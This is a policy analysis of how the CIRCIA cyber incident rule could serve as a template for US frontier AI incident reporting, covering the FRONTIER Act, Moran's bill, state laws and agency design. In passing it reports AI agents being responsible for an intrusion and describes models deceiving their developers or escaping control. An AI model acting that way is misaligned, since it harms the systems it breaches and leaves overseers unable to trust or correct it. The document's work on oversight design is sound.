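# CIRCIA's cyber incident reporting rule as a template for federal AI incident reporting

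## What CIRCIA requires and which AI bills resemble it

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a 2022 United States federal law. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and banks, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The requirement takes effect only when CISA finishes a detailed rule, which was still awaiting publication in late November 2026.

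Three states have enacted safety laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have proposed federal requirements to report AI incidents. The federal proposals are much like CIRCIA in that a company would have to tell a federal department about a dangerous event soon after it had reason to believe the event had happened. CIRCIA is therefore a natural precedent for anyone drafting or running such a system, whether or not the drafters of the AI bills consulted it.

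### Why Congress passed CIRCIA

For years the government relied on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) traces the move to mandatory reporting to concern over two attacks. In the first, discovered in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to network software from the Texas firm SolarWinds to get into federal agencies and large companies. The government learned of it largely because a private security firm that had also been attacked chose to disclose it. In the second, in May 2021, criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's computers with ransomware (software that makes data unusable until the victim pays). The company shut down its pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, and paid the ransom. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised further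 fears of attacks on American infrastructure, and President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022.

CIRCIA imposes two core duties. A "covered entity", meaning an organization subject to the law, must report a "covered cyber incident" to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. It must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The 72-hour deadline applies even if the investigation is unfinished, and a company that learns more later must send a supplemental report. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, a company would have to report a ransom payment even if the attack behind it was too minor to count as a covered cyber incident, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

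None of this is in effect yet. As of November 2026, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else does so voluntarily, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The more detailed reporting form that CISA released on 9 November is part of the existing voluntary system, not the start of mandatory reporting under CIRCIA.

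### How a statute becomes a binding rule

A federal agency can make rules that bind companies only if Congress has given it that power by statute. The agency first publishes a draft rule, which is not binding, as a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews major rules, then examines the revised text. After that, the agency publishes the final rule and its effective date.

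CIRCIA depends heavily on this process because Congress wrote the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines into the law but left CISA to decide which organizations are covered entities and which incidents are serious enough to report. Until CISA does so, a company cannot know whether the law applies to it.

CISA had until 15 March 2024 to propose the rule, and then 18 months from publication to issue the final version, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal in the Federal Register on 4 April 2024. Commenters objected that it would cover too many companies and flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents. They also said that CISA had done little to align the rule with existing reporting requirements, and that the reports would collect sensitive information from victims. In February 2026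 CISA announced online "town halls" to gather further comments, and on 1 October 2026 it sent a final rule to OIRA, about a year after the legal deadline for issuing it.

The rule was still at OIRA on 11 November, and its final provisions and effective date remain unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). The executive order governing these reviews allows OIRA 90 days, with extensions. The rule arrived on 1 October, so the initial 90 days end on 30 December.

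Some legal commentary does not clearly distinguish the proposal from the final rule. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, which is plausible, but it also describes what the final rule "will" cover using the terms of the 2024 proposal, including a test of company size. When CISA announced the town halls, it invited proposals to modify or drop that test. The final rule may well keep it, but the rule is unpublished, so nobody outside the government can know yet.

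### The state laws

Three states have enacted laws on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time): California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists all three as state statutes on the same subject in its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the main federal bill.

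The term "critical safety incident," which recurs in the federal debate, comes from SB 53. It refers to an event that a developer must report, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) or the loss of control over a model.

More states may follow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew a bill earlier in 2026 that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that he plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by then.

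### The federal proposals

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 to get reactions before introducing a bill. The draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

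The draft would also have extended a cybersecurity law other than CIRCIA, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The 2015 act protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats, but it does not require anyone to report anything. The act shares the initials CISA with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

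Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers only reporting. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models and developers that pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have seven days to report certain events and, more unusually, certain capabilities, such as a model's ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

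The third text is the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and then to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

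The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, combines incident reporting with published safety frameworks, outside audits and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The reporting duty falls on every "frontier developer", which the bill defines as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

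### What the November election changes

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. If H.R. 9925 and Moran's bill lapse, sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the 120th Congress, where each would get a new number and committee referral. CIRCIA is already law, so the change of Congress does not affect it.

Democrats will also control both chambers of the new Congress, having won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan will therefore be in the majority on Energy and Commerce, the committee with primary jurisdiction over her bill, and she is already rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to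 build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of the new version, with the full text to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the new version would let stricter state laws survive, whereas the July bill would have barred states from imposing new incident reporting duties of their own. Until the full text is out, the July bill is the last complete draft.

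Moran's party is going into the minority, but support for his issue has grown. He chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. The caucus has more than two dozen House members and plans to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response group that assesses the causes of AI incidents for Congress. The business group Leadership Now Project has called for mandatory AI incident reporting.

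Passage is uncertain. Fifty-six senators are four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. His White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress also hasn't settled which committee would take the lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

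### Which resemblances are documented

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors do not name CIRCIA among the bill's origins. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the three state laws "closely related". CIRCIA is not named in that summary, in the FRONTIER Act's incident reporting provisions, or anywhere in Moran's bill. This is only weak evidence against a link, because drafters seldom credit their models inside a bill, and a hearing transcript or staff memo could still establish one. For now, any claim that these bills borrowed from CIRCIA is an inference from similar wording.

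The FRONTIER Act shares CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline and "reasonable belief" standard, but this is weak evidence that the bill was modeled on CIRCIA. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. California's SB 53 also allows 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 started the clock when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, which is nearly the FRONTIER Act's phrase. The state laws are therefore at least as likely a source as CIRCIA, though New York's drafters may have had CIRCIA in mind. Both CIRCIA and the FRONTIER Act also have a 24-hour deadline, but CIRCIA's is for telling CISA about a ransom payment, while the FRONTIER Act's is for telling the police about danger to life.

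Despite its longer deadline, Moran's bill shows stronger signs of borrowing from CIRCIA in how it protects the company that reports. It would keep the report, and any material created solely to prepare it, out of evidence, and CIRCIA has a clause with almost the same wording. Both texts also bar governments from using a report to regulate the company that sent it, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing because the 2015 information-sharing act has a similar protection.

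Moran's bill also resembles CIRCIA in making the duty to report depend on a regulation. Nobody would owe a report under the bill until the Secretary of Commerce had issued regulations designating the covered developers, just as nobody owes one under CIRCIA until CISA has finished its rule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines both the developer and the incident in the statute. Its reporting duty would wait only for the Under Secretary to open a channel for reports, which the bill requires within 180 days of enactment.

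## Deciding what the reports are for and who receives them

According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CIRCIA's reports are meant to let CISA send help quickly to a company under attack, spot trends across reports from different industries, and warn other companies so they can protect themselves.

The statute, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires CISA to study the reports for the methods attackers use to get past security controls. If a threat is still under way, CISA must immediately search the report for threat indicators (technical traces, such as an internet address the attacker used) and send them to potential targets in anonymized form. Within 24 hours of receiving any report, CISA must also make the information available to the appropriate federal agencies, as chosen by the President or a designee. Govinfo's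 *Federal sharing of incident reports* requires any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report from a company to pass it to CISA within 24 hours.

CISA has more time for its other duties. It must publish anonymized findings and recommendations every quarter. When an incident is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public health, CISA must review what happened and tell others how to prevent similar incidents. Once the rule is in effect, it must also brief congressional leaders every month, and each briefing must summarize the known uses of the reports. An AI bill could usefully copy the requirement to summarize uses, since Congress would soon see if an agency was collecting reports without using them.

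CIRCIA therefore gives one agency several jobs that some in the AI industry would keep apart. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, distinguished three of them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In information sharing, companies and governments exchange information continuously so that everyone can learn. In incident reporting, a company reports an incident once to an authority. Incident response contains the damage. The Forum warned against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond. The warning is sound, though the Forum runs its own information-sharing channel and so has an interest in keeping sharing separate from regulation.

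### Reporting an attack and reporting your own product

The analogy between CIRCIA and the AI bills is weakest in how the reporting organization relates to the incident. A hospital that reports a ransomware attack is the victim of a crime, whereas a frontier developer reporting a loss of control is describing a failure of something it built.

The analogy to cyberattacks holds for some AI incidents. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the developer is a victim in the same way as a hospital that gets hacked. The hospital may also have neglected its security and have reasons to keep quiet about it. But when a model deceives its own developer, there may be no outside attacker.

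A hospital that reports a cyberattack can expect some benefit, such as help removing the intruder. An AI developer probably knows its model better than any agency does, so it has less use for an agency's help, and its report could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or an order to suspend the model. The developer is also more likely to keep an incident hidden by not reporting it, because the only evidence of a model's deception may be in the developer's own logs, whereas a ransomware attack often stops services that the public relies on. Outsiders sometimes find out first, as in July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion several days before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible.

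Makers of cars and medical devices are closer precedents than hospitals, because they too must report on their own products. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that device manufacturers file 90 percent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to. It also describes car manufacturers that denied defects existed and gave regulators confusing answers when it was unclear which documents about defects they had to hand over. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. A legal duty can evidently get makers to report, but they will exploit vague wording.

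The case for leniency also changes. Punishing a company for having been attacked seems unfair, which is a reason to go easy on a CIRCIA reporter even if leniency yields no extra reports. That reason doesn't apply to a company whose own product caused harm. Leniency toward that company rests on the practical argument that companies will disclose more if the penalties are lighter.

However, some evidence supports sending reports to an agency that can prosecute. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general, who have that power. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies that feared enforcement took more care. A breached company is a victim but is also responsible for other people's data, so it falls somewhere between the hospital and the AI developer.

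Leniency is easier to defend for near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim report a consensus among safety researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. Leniency can also apply to mandatory reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the European Union's aviation rules, which make some reports mandatory, treat the reporter non-punitively and require identifying details to be removed. However, aviation's protections go largely to individuals such as pilots and mechanics, who are in a very different position from the company that built the aircraft when they admit a mistake.

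Finally, an agency that receives an AI incident report has different work to do. CISA can help a hospital that reports an attack and send the attacker's internet address to other hospitals. An agency that learns of a loss of control has to check the developer's account, judge whether the model is safe to keep running and find out whether other developers' models have the same fault. Wei and Heim note that companies can patch a security flaw, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. The agency may have no information it can share the next day that would protect anyone.

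Anonymity is also harder to preserve for AI developers. CIRCIA will cover enough companies that a quarterly summary need not identify any of them, but very few companies train frontier models, so rivals could often guess which one a summary described. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports, but with so few developers, the categories might have to be so broad that readers would learn little from them.

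### Confidential reporting, as in aviation

American aviation addresses the fear that reporting will lead to punishment by dividing the work among three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports for enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has no regulatory power.

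The best argument for this model is the number of reports it collects, more than two million since 1975, including information that no other source provided. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm. A mandatory duty to report only serious harm would miss nearly all near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them.

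*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before the state enacted SB 53, describes NASA's system as an example of confidential reporting and lists CISA's role under CIRCIA among existing systems for reporting adverse events. CIRCIA was therefore part of the discussion in California, though this doesn't show that SB 53's drafters copied anything from it.

The railroads' experience is the strongest evidence against the aviation model. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, and the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs. In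 AI, cooperation as close as that between the FAA and the airlines could also let companies gain too much influence over their regulator.

Wei and Heim reached these conclusions by comparing nine American industries with well-established incident reporting, from nuclear power to pesticides. They used earlier literature to build a framework of seven design features, including a system's goal, who receives the reports and whether reporting is mandatory, and then classified selected systems from each industry. Because they chose industries with robust reporting, the comparison can show what these systems have in common but not which features made them work. The railroad program comes closest to a test, since it kept the operator and much of the design and still failed. RAND lists Wei and Heim's paper as an external publication, so it is not a RAND recommendation.

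Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems are meant both for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable for them. The two goals call for opposite designs, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

Dixon and Frase (2024) propose such a combination in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They recommend requiring companies to report certain incidents, allowing individuals and groups to report others voluntarily, and giving the public its own easy reporting channel. An independent agency would investigate the significant cases.

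One review examined AI incident databases, government initiatives and the reporting systems used in healthcare, transportation and cybersecurity. Its main evidence concerns how much voluntary systems miss. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state in a similar period. But the voluntary system was for "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so the two counts probably don't measure the same thing.

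A second comparison is closer to AI because it concerns makers of products. Between 2016 and 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. These figures also aren't directly comparable, since the first counts investigations and the second counts reports, but the agency still learned of hundreds of crashes through the order in less than two years.

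The case for also taking reports from outsiders is stronger when a company reports on itself, because someone else has to be able to contradict it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests supporting independent databases so that governments can check industry reports against them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those were operational incidents in commercial services, so the figure may not apply to a model that escapes control, but it suggests that a company's own monitoring will not catch everything.

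The July text of the FRONTIER Act is partway to a hybrid because both developers and members of the public could use its confidential reporting channel, but it has no independent investigator.

### Reporting as a security measure

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wants the government to be able to stop a threat as well as learn from it.

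Under this proposal, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit a software flaw. Any later event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and would have access to the model to investigate the cause. It could then require all relevant developers, including those that had reported nothing, to improve their safeguards.

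This handles the problem of self-reporting better than the other models do. The developer commits in advance to claims about what its model cannot do, so it has less room to argue later that an awkward discovery doesn't count. The agency also has the powers needed to deal with a dangerous product, which CIRCIA had little reason to provide. But the developer writes the case, and if its claims are vague, few events will contradict them, so someone in government would need to review each case before release. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally.

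Ortega argued that AI, nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research could each kill thousands of people in a short time, and justified each part of the proposal by its similarity to American rules in the other three fields. These comparisons show that governments already impose such duties on dangerous industries, but not that the duties work there or would work in AI.

### What happens after a report arrives

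CISA's reporting form of 9 November 2026 is a small example of choosing questions to suit later analysis. Its questions cover whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking or an insider. They also cover the attacker's behavior, using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for cyberattack tactics and techniques. According to MeriTalk, the shared terms let CISA compare reports more easily and connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated.

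An AI agency could not just copy the form, because AI has no vocabulary with the same standing. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI harms, hosts several classification systems, none of which covers the whole database. Someone would have to choose or write a system before reports arrived, or the agency would not be able to compare them.

Better questions are of little use without people to study the answers, and those people need a secure institution. The Cyber Safety Review Board was created in 2022 under an executive order to investigate cyberattacks as the NTSB investigates plane crashes. Its best-known report, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft was both the victim and the maker of the product, a position close to that of an AI developer. The board concluded that Microsoft could have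 prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate, which a company is unlikely to say about itself in a 72-hour report.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel evidence and was not established by statute. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Nobody had revived the board by July 2026. The NTSB, which Congress established by law, has lasted about sixty years. CIRCIA's requirement to review significant incidents is also in statute, so a department head cannot abolish it alone. However, CISA would carry out the reviews itself, not an independent body.

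An AI investigator would need a budget as well as a legal mandate, because a statute does not guarantee funding. Hunton reports that a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding postponed CISA's public meetings on the CIRCIA rule in spring 2026.

### Which agency should receive the reports

CISA already has channels for receiving reports and will have to share what it learns within a day. It is the obvious recipient for reports of stolen model weights, but is less obviously suited to handling a model that escapes control or helps someone design a pathogen. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, saw no reason to believe that CISA had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological or nuclear threats, or with algorithmic discrimination. The frontier bills have little to do with algorithmic discrimination, but the concern about chemical, biological and nuclear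 threats does apply to them.

Croxton and colleagues preferred NIST, which sets technical standards and does not punish companies. They estimated that the voluntary system they had in mind would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. CIRCIA received $73.9 million in fiscal 2024, so a mandatory AI system could well cost more than their estimate.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would also have NIST receive voluntary reports, in coordination with CISA. But the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST a role in enforcement as well. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, and NIST would have to notify the Attorney General of any developer that did not. This might make companies less willing to tell NIST about their mistakes.

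The FRONTIER Act would send mandatory reports to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose superior, the Secretary of Commerce, could suspend a dangerous model. Aviation separates these roles. Combining them gives a developer more reason to hide a problem, but it also puts the warning in the department that can act on it. The bill's July text weakens that advantage by not requiring the Under Secretary to pass urgent reports to the Secretary. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money for the office.

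Moran's bill would have developers report directly to the Secretary of Commerce, and it would bar using a report to regulate the developer that sent it. That protection makes sense when the report concerns a dangerous capability, because a developer that finds one before anyone has misused it is in much the same position as a pilot reporting a near miss. The protection is harder to justify once a model has hurt someone.

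Mandatory reports of serious incidents are better sent to an office with power over the product, despite the risk that companies will conceal incidents. Regulators already receive most mandatory reports in the industries that Wei and Heim studied, and the government may need to stop an out-of-control model the same day it learns of the problem. Reports of near misses could go to NIST or another body that does not punish companies, provided that Congress does not give that body enforcement duties.

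CISA could be useful without being the first to receive reports. The Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact for reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies, which it routes to the responsible agencies. An AI bill could require the Commerce Department to do the same with AI incidents, and could borrow the 24-hour deadline in CIRCIA's sharing rule for sending CISA any report of stolen model weights.

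## Deciding who must report

Congress left it to CISA to define the covered entities, but required each to be "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector". CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule that is not yet final, turns that requirement into a two-part test. An organization must belong to one of 16 sectors listed in a presidential directive, and it must either exceed a size limit or meet a criterion written for a particular kind of business.

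### How the 2024 proposal decides

The sector step excludes few organizations. The sectors include energy, water, healthcare (which covers cemeteries), and food and agriculture. According to its official plan, the food and agriculture sector had more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service establishments and about 2.1 million farms. An organization can therefore be in a sector without owning critical infrastructure, which the directive defines as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. Law firms, advertising firms and think tanks are among CISA's examples of organizations that generally fall outside every sector.

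The size limit comes from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that sets the maximum size of a small business in each industry. The limit ranges from 100 to 1,500 employees in some industries and from $2.25 million to $47 million in annual revenue in others.

The sector criteria apply even to organizations below the SBA's limit, though some have their own minimums. They cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, local governments with at least 50,000 residents, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and internet service providers of any size.

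A hotel chain with 20,000 employees and $2 billion in revenue would be a covered entity because it is above every limit in the SBA's table, even though the proposal has no criterion for its sector, commercial facilities. An internet service provider with ten employees and $1 million in revenue is below every limit, but it would also be covered because it meets the criterion for the communications sector. A restaurant of the same size would not have to report.

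The reporting duty covers the whole organization. CISA gives the example of a company with 20 chemical distribution sites, five of them subject to federal anti-terrorism standards. The company would have to report a substantial incident at any of the 20. CISA argued that companies would otherwise lose time working out which sites an attack had reached.

That example also shows the risk of borrowing another program's list. Congress had let the authority for the anti-terrorism standards expire before CISA published the proposal, so CISA had to include a substitute criterion in case Congress did not renew it.

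### How many organizations, and at what cost

CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations, which would file 210,525 reports through 2033. It expected the first reports in 2026, which means about 26,000 reports a year, or one for every 12 covered organizations. CISA acknowledged that the number of reports was hard to predict because no comparable program existed.

CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government. The rule's delay has put the yearly schedule out of date, but the breakdown is still informative. About two-thirds of industry's cost would come in the first two years, and the largest item overall was becoming familiar with the rule. CISA assumed that about 12.9 million organizations would spend something on this, or roughly 40 for every covered entity. A test that almost any business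 might meet therefore imposes costs on many businesses that don't meet it.

CISA expected the program to cost $115.9 million a year to run. It thought much of this cost would stay the same if fewer organizations had to report, because it would still have to build and maintain the technology. An AI reporting office would likewise have to pay for a secure system and expert staff even if it received only a few reports a year.

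### The dispute over breadth

Some commenters wanted CISA to cover only organizations that own or operate critical infrastructure. They argued that the size test would bring in large companies that own none, contrary to the purpose of the law.

CISA replied that Congress could have used the directive's definition of "critical infrastructure" if it had wanted the narrower scope. Congress instead referred to entities in a sector. This is a strong argument that CISA has the power to cover more than owners and operators, and CISA stopped well short of covering everyone in the 16 sectors.

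It is less clear that the size test is a good use of that power. The statute requires CISA to base its definition on how much harm an attack on an organization could cause, how likely an attack is, and how much an attack would help to disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA reads these as factors to weigh, so an organization need not score highly on all of them. The hotel chain's link to critical infrastructure is weak. CISA agreed that size does not always indicate how critical an organization is, but said that an attack on one company can have unexpected effects on others.

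CISA's main practical reason for requiring a broad group of organizations to report was that it needs many reports to detect trends and warn other companies. The number of reports depends on both who must report and which incidents they must report. CISA thought the statute gave it less freedom over which incidents to include, so it compensated by defining "covered entity" more broadly.

CISA also argued that attackers favor large organizations. In Verizon's 2023 study of data breaches, organizations with more than 1,000 employees suffered 41 percent of the incidents for which Verizon knew the victim's size, though only about 0.1 percent of American companies are that large. But CISA says large companies are more likely to notice an intrusion early, so some of the difference may come from better detection.

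At the town halls in June 2026, many speakers asked CISA to drop the size test. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that CISA did not commit to narrowing the definition, but that officials repeatedly asked for concrete suggestions on the sector criteria. The three lawyers take these requests as a sign that CISA may be considering targeted clarifications. They also note that the final rule may not settle whether CIRCIA applies to companies outside the United States.

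Dropping the size test would probably reduce the number of covered entities by less than the test's opponents hope. CRN's *CISA: Nearly 311,000 'Small Entities' Covered By Proposed Cyberattack Reporting Rules* reports that CISA estimated 310,855 of the covered entities would be small, leaving only about 5,400 that would not. The comparison is rough because the legal category of "small entities" also includes small local governments and many nonprofits, but it suggests that most organizations would be covered through the sector criteria.

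Dropping the size-based criterion would exempt many of the companies best able to report, and it would leave commercial facilities, dams, and food and agriculture with no criterion. If CISA wants fewer covered entities, tightening the sector criteria would achieve more.

### How the AI bills choose developers

The AI bills base coverage first on the model rather than the industry. Under the U.S. House draft of the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer by using 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose model, including any used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. The bill adds duties for companies with higher revenue and higher spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies.

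| Tier | Additional test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time of its release |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | The duties above; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; send the government regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally; register and pay a fee |
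| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The duties above; retain a licensed outside organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The bill is right to place incident reporting in the lowest tier. A stolen model is just as dangerous when its developer has few customers, and an occasional report costs much less than an annual audit.

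The higher tiers have a gap, however, because a company must meet both financial tests to enter them. A startup that had spent $3 billion on development but had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report a loss of control but would not need a safety framework, in which the bill requires developers to explain how they identify such incidents. Congress could close the gap by letting high spending alone qualify a company as large.

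Moran's bill, also drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no numerical threshold. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue regulations that designate developers and set "capability or other thresholds". All designated developers would have the same reporting duty.

In setting the thresholds, the Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things that the bill makes reportable. This criterion measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it is partly circular. The Secretary may need a developer's test results to know that a model is dangerous, but the developer would not have to report anything until the Secretary had designated the model. If a developer discovered that its undesignated model could help someone build a biological weapon, the bill would not require the developer to tell anyone.

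### What the small number of developers changes

Most of the dispute over CIRCIA's scope would not arise with frontier AI, because only a few companies train frontier models. A company knows whether it has carried out a training run of 10^26 operations, so nobody needs to estimate how many millions of businesses will read the rule to find out whether it covers them. The agency can also read every report it receives. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, which would be hard for an agency that received 26,000 a year.

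Because so few companies would have to report, there is less reason to limit the duty to certain models. CIRCIA's duty covers a whole organization, but both AI bills cover only incidents that involve a frontier or designated model. A frontier developer that lost control of a smaller model might not have to report it, even though that model could share training methods and faults with the larger one. Congress could follow CIRCIA and apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's models. This would not increase the number of companies that must report, but the definition of an incident would have to exclude trivial failures.

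Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could again leave too many companies having to report. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with little additional computation. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later modification that "the developer" makes. On one reading, the company has now trained a frontier model and must report incidents, as must everyone else who does the same. On another, only the company's own computation counts, so it doesn't have to report even if it has removed the model's safeguards.

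Neither reading is satisfactory. The broad reading could cover many small businesses and researchers, some of whom would not know how much computation the original developer had used. The narrow reading could leave incidents unreported, because the original developer cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

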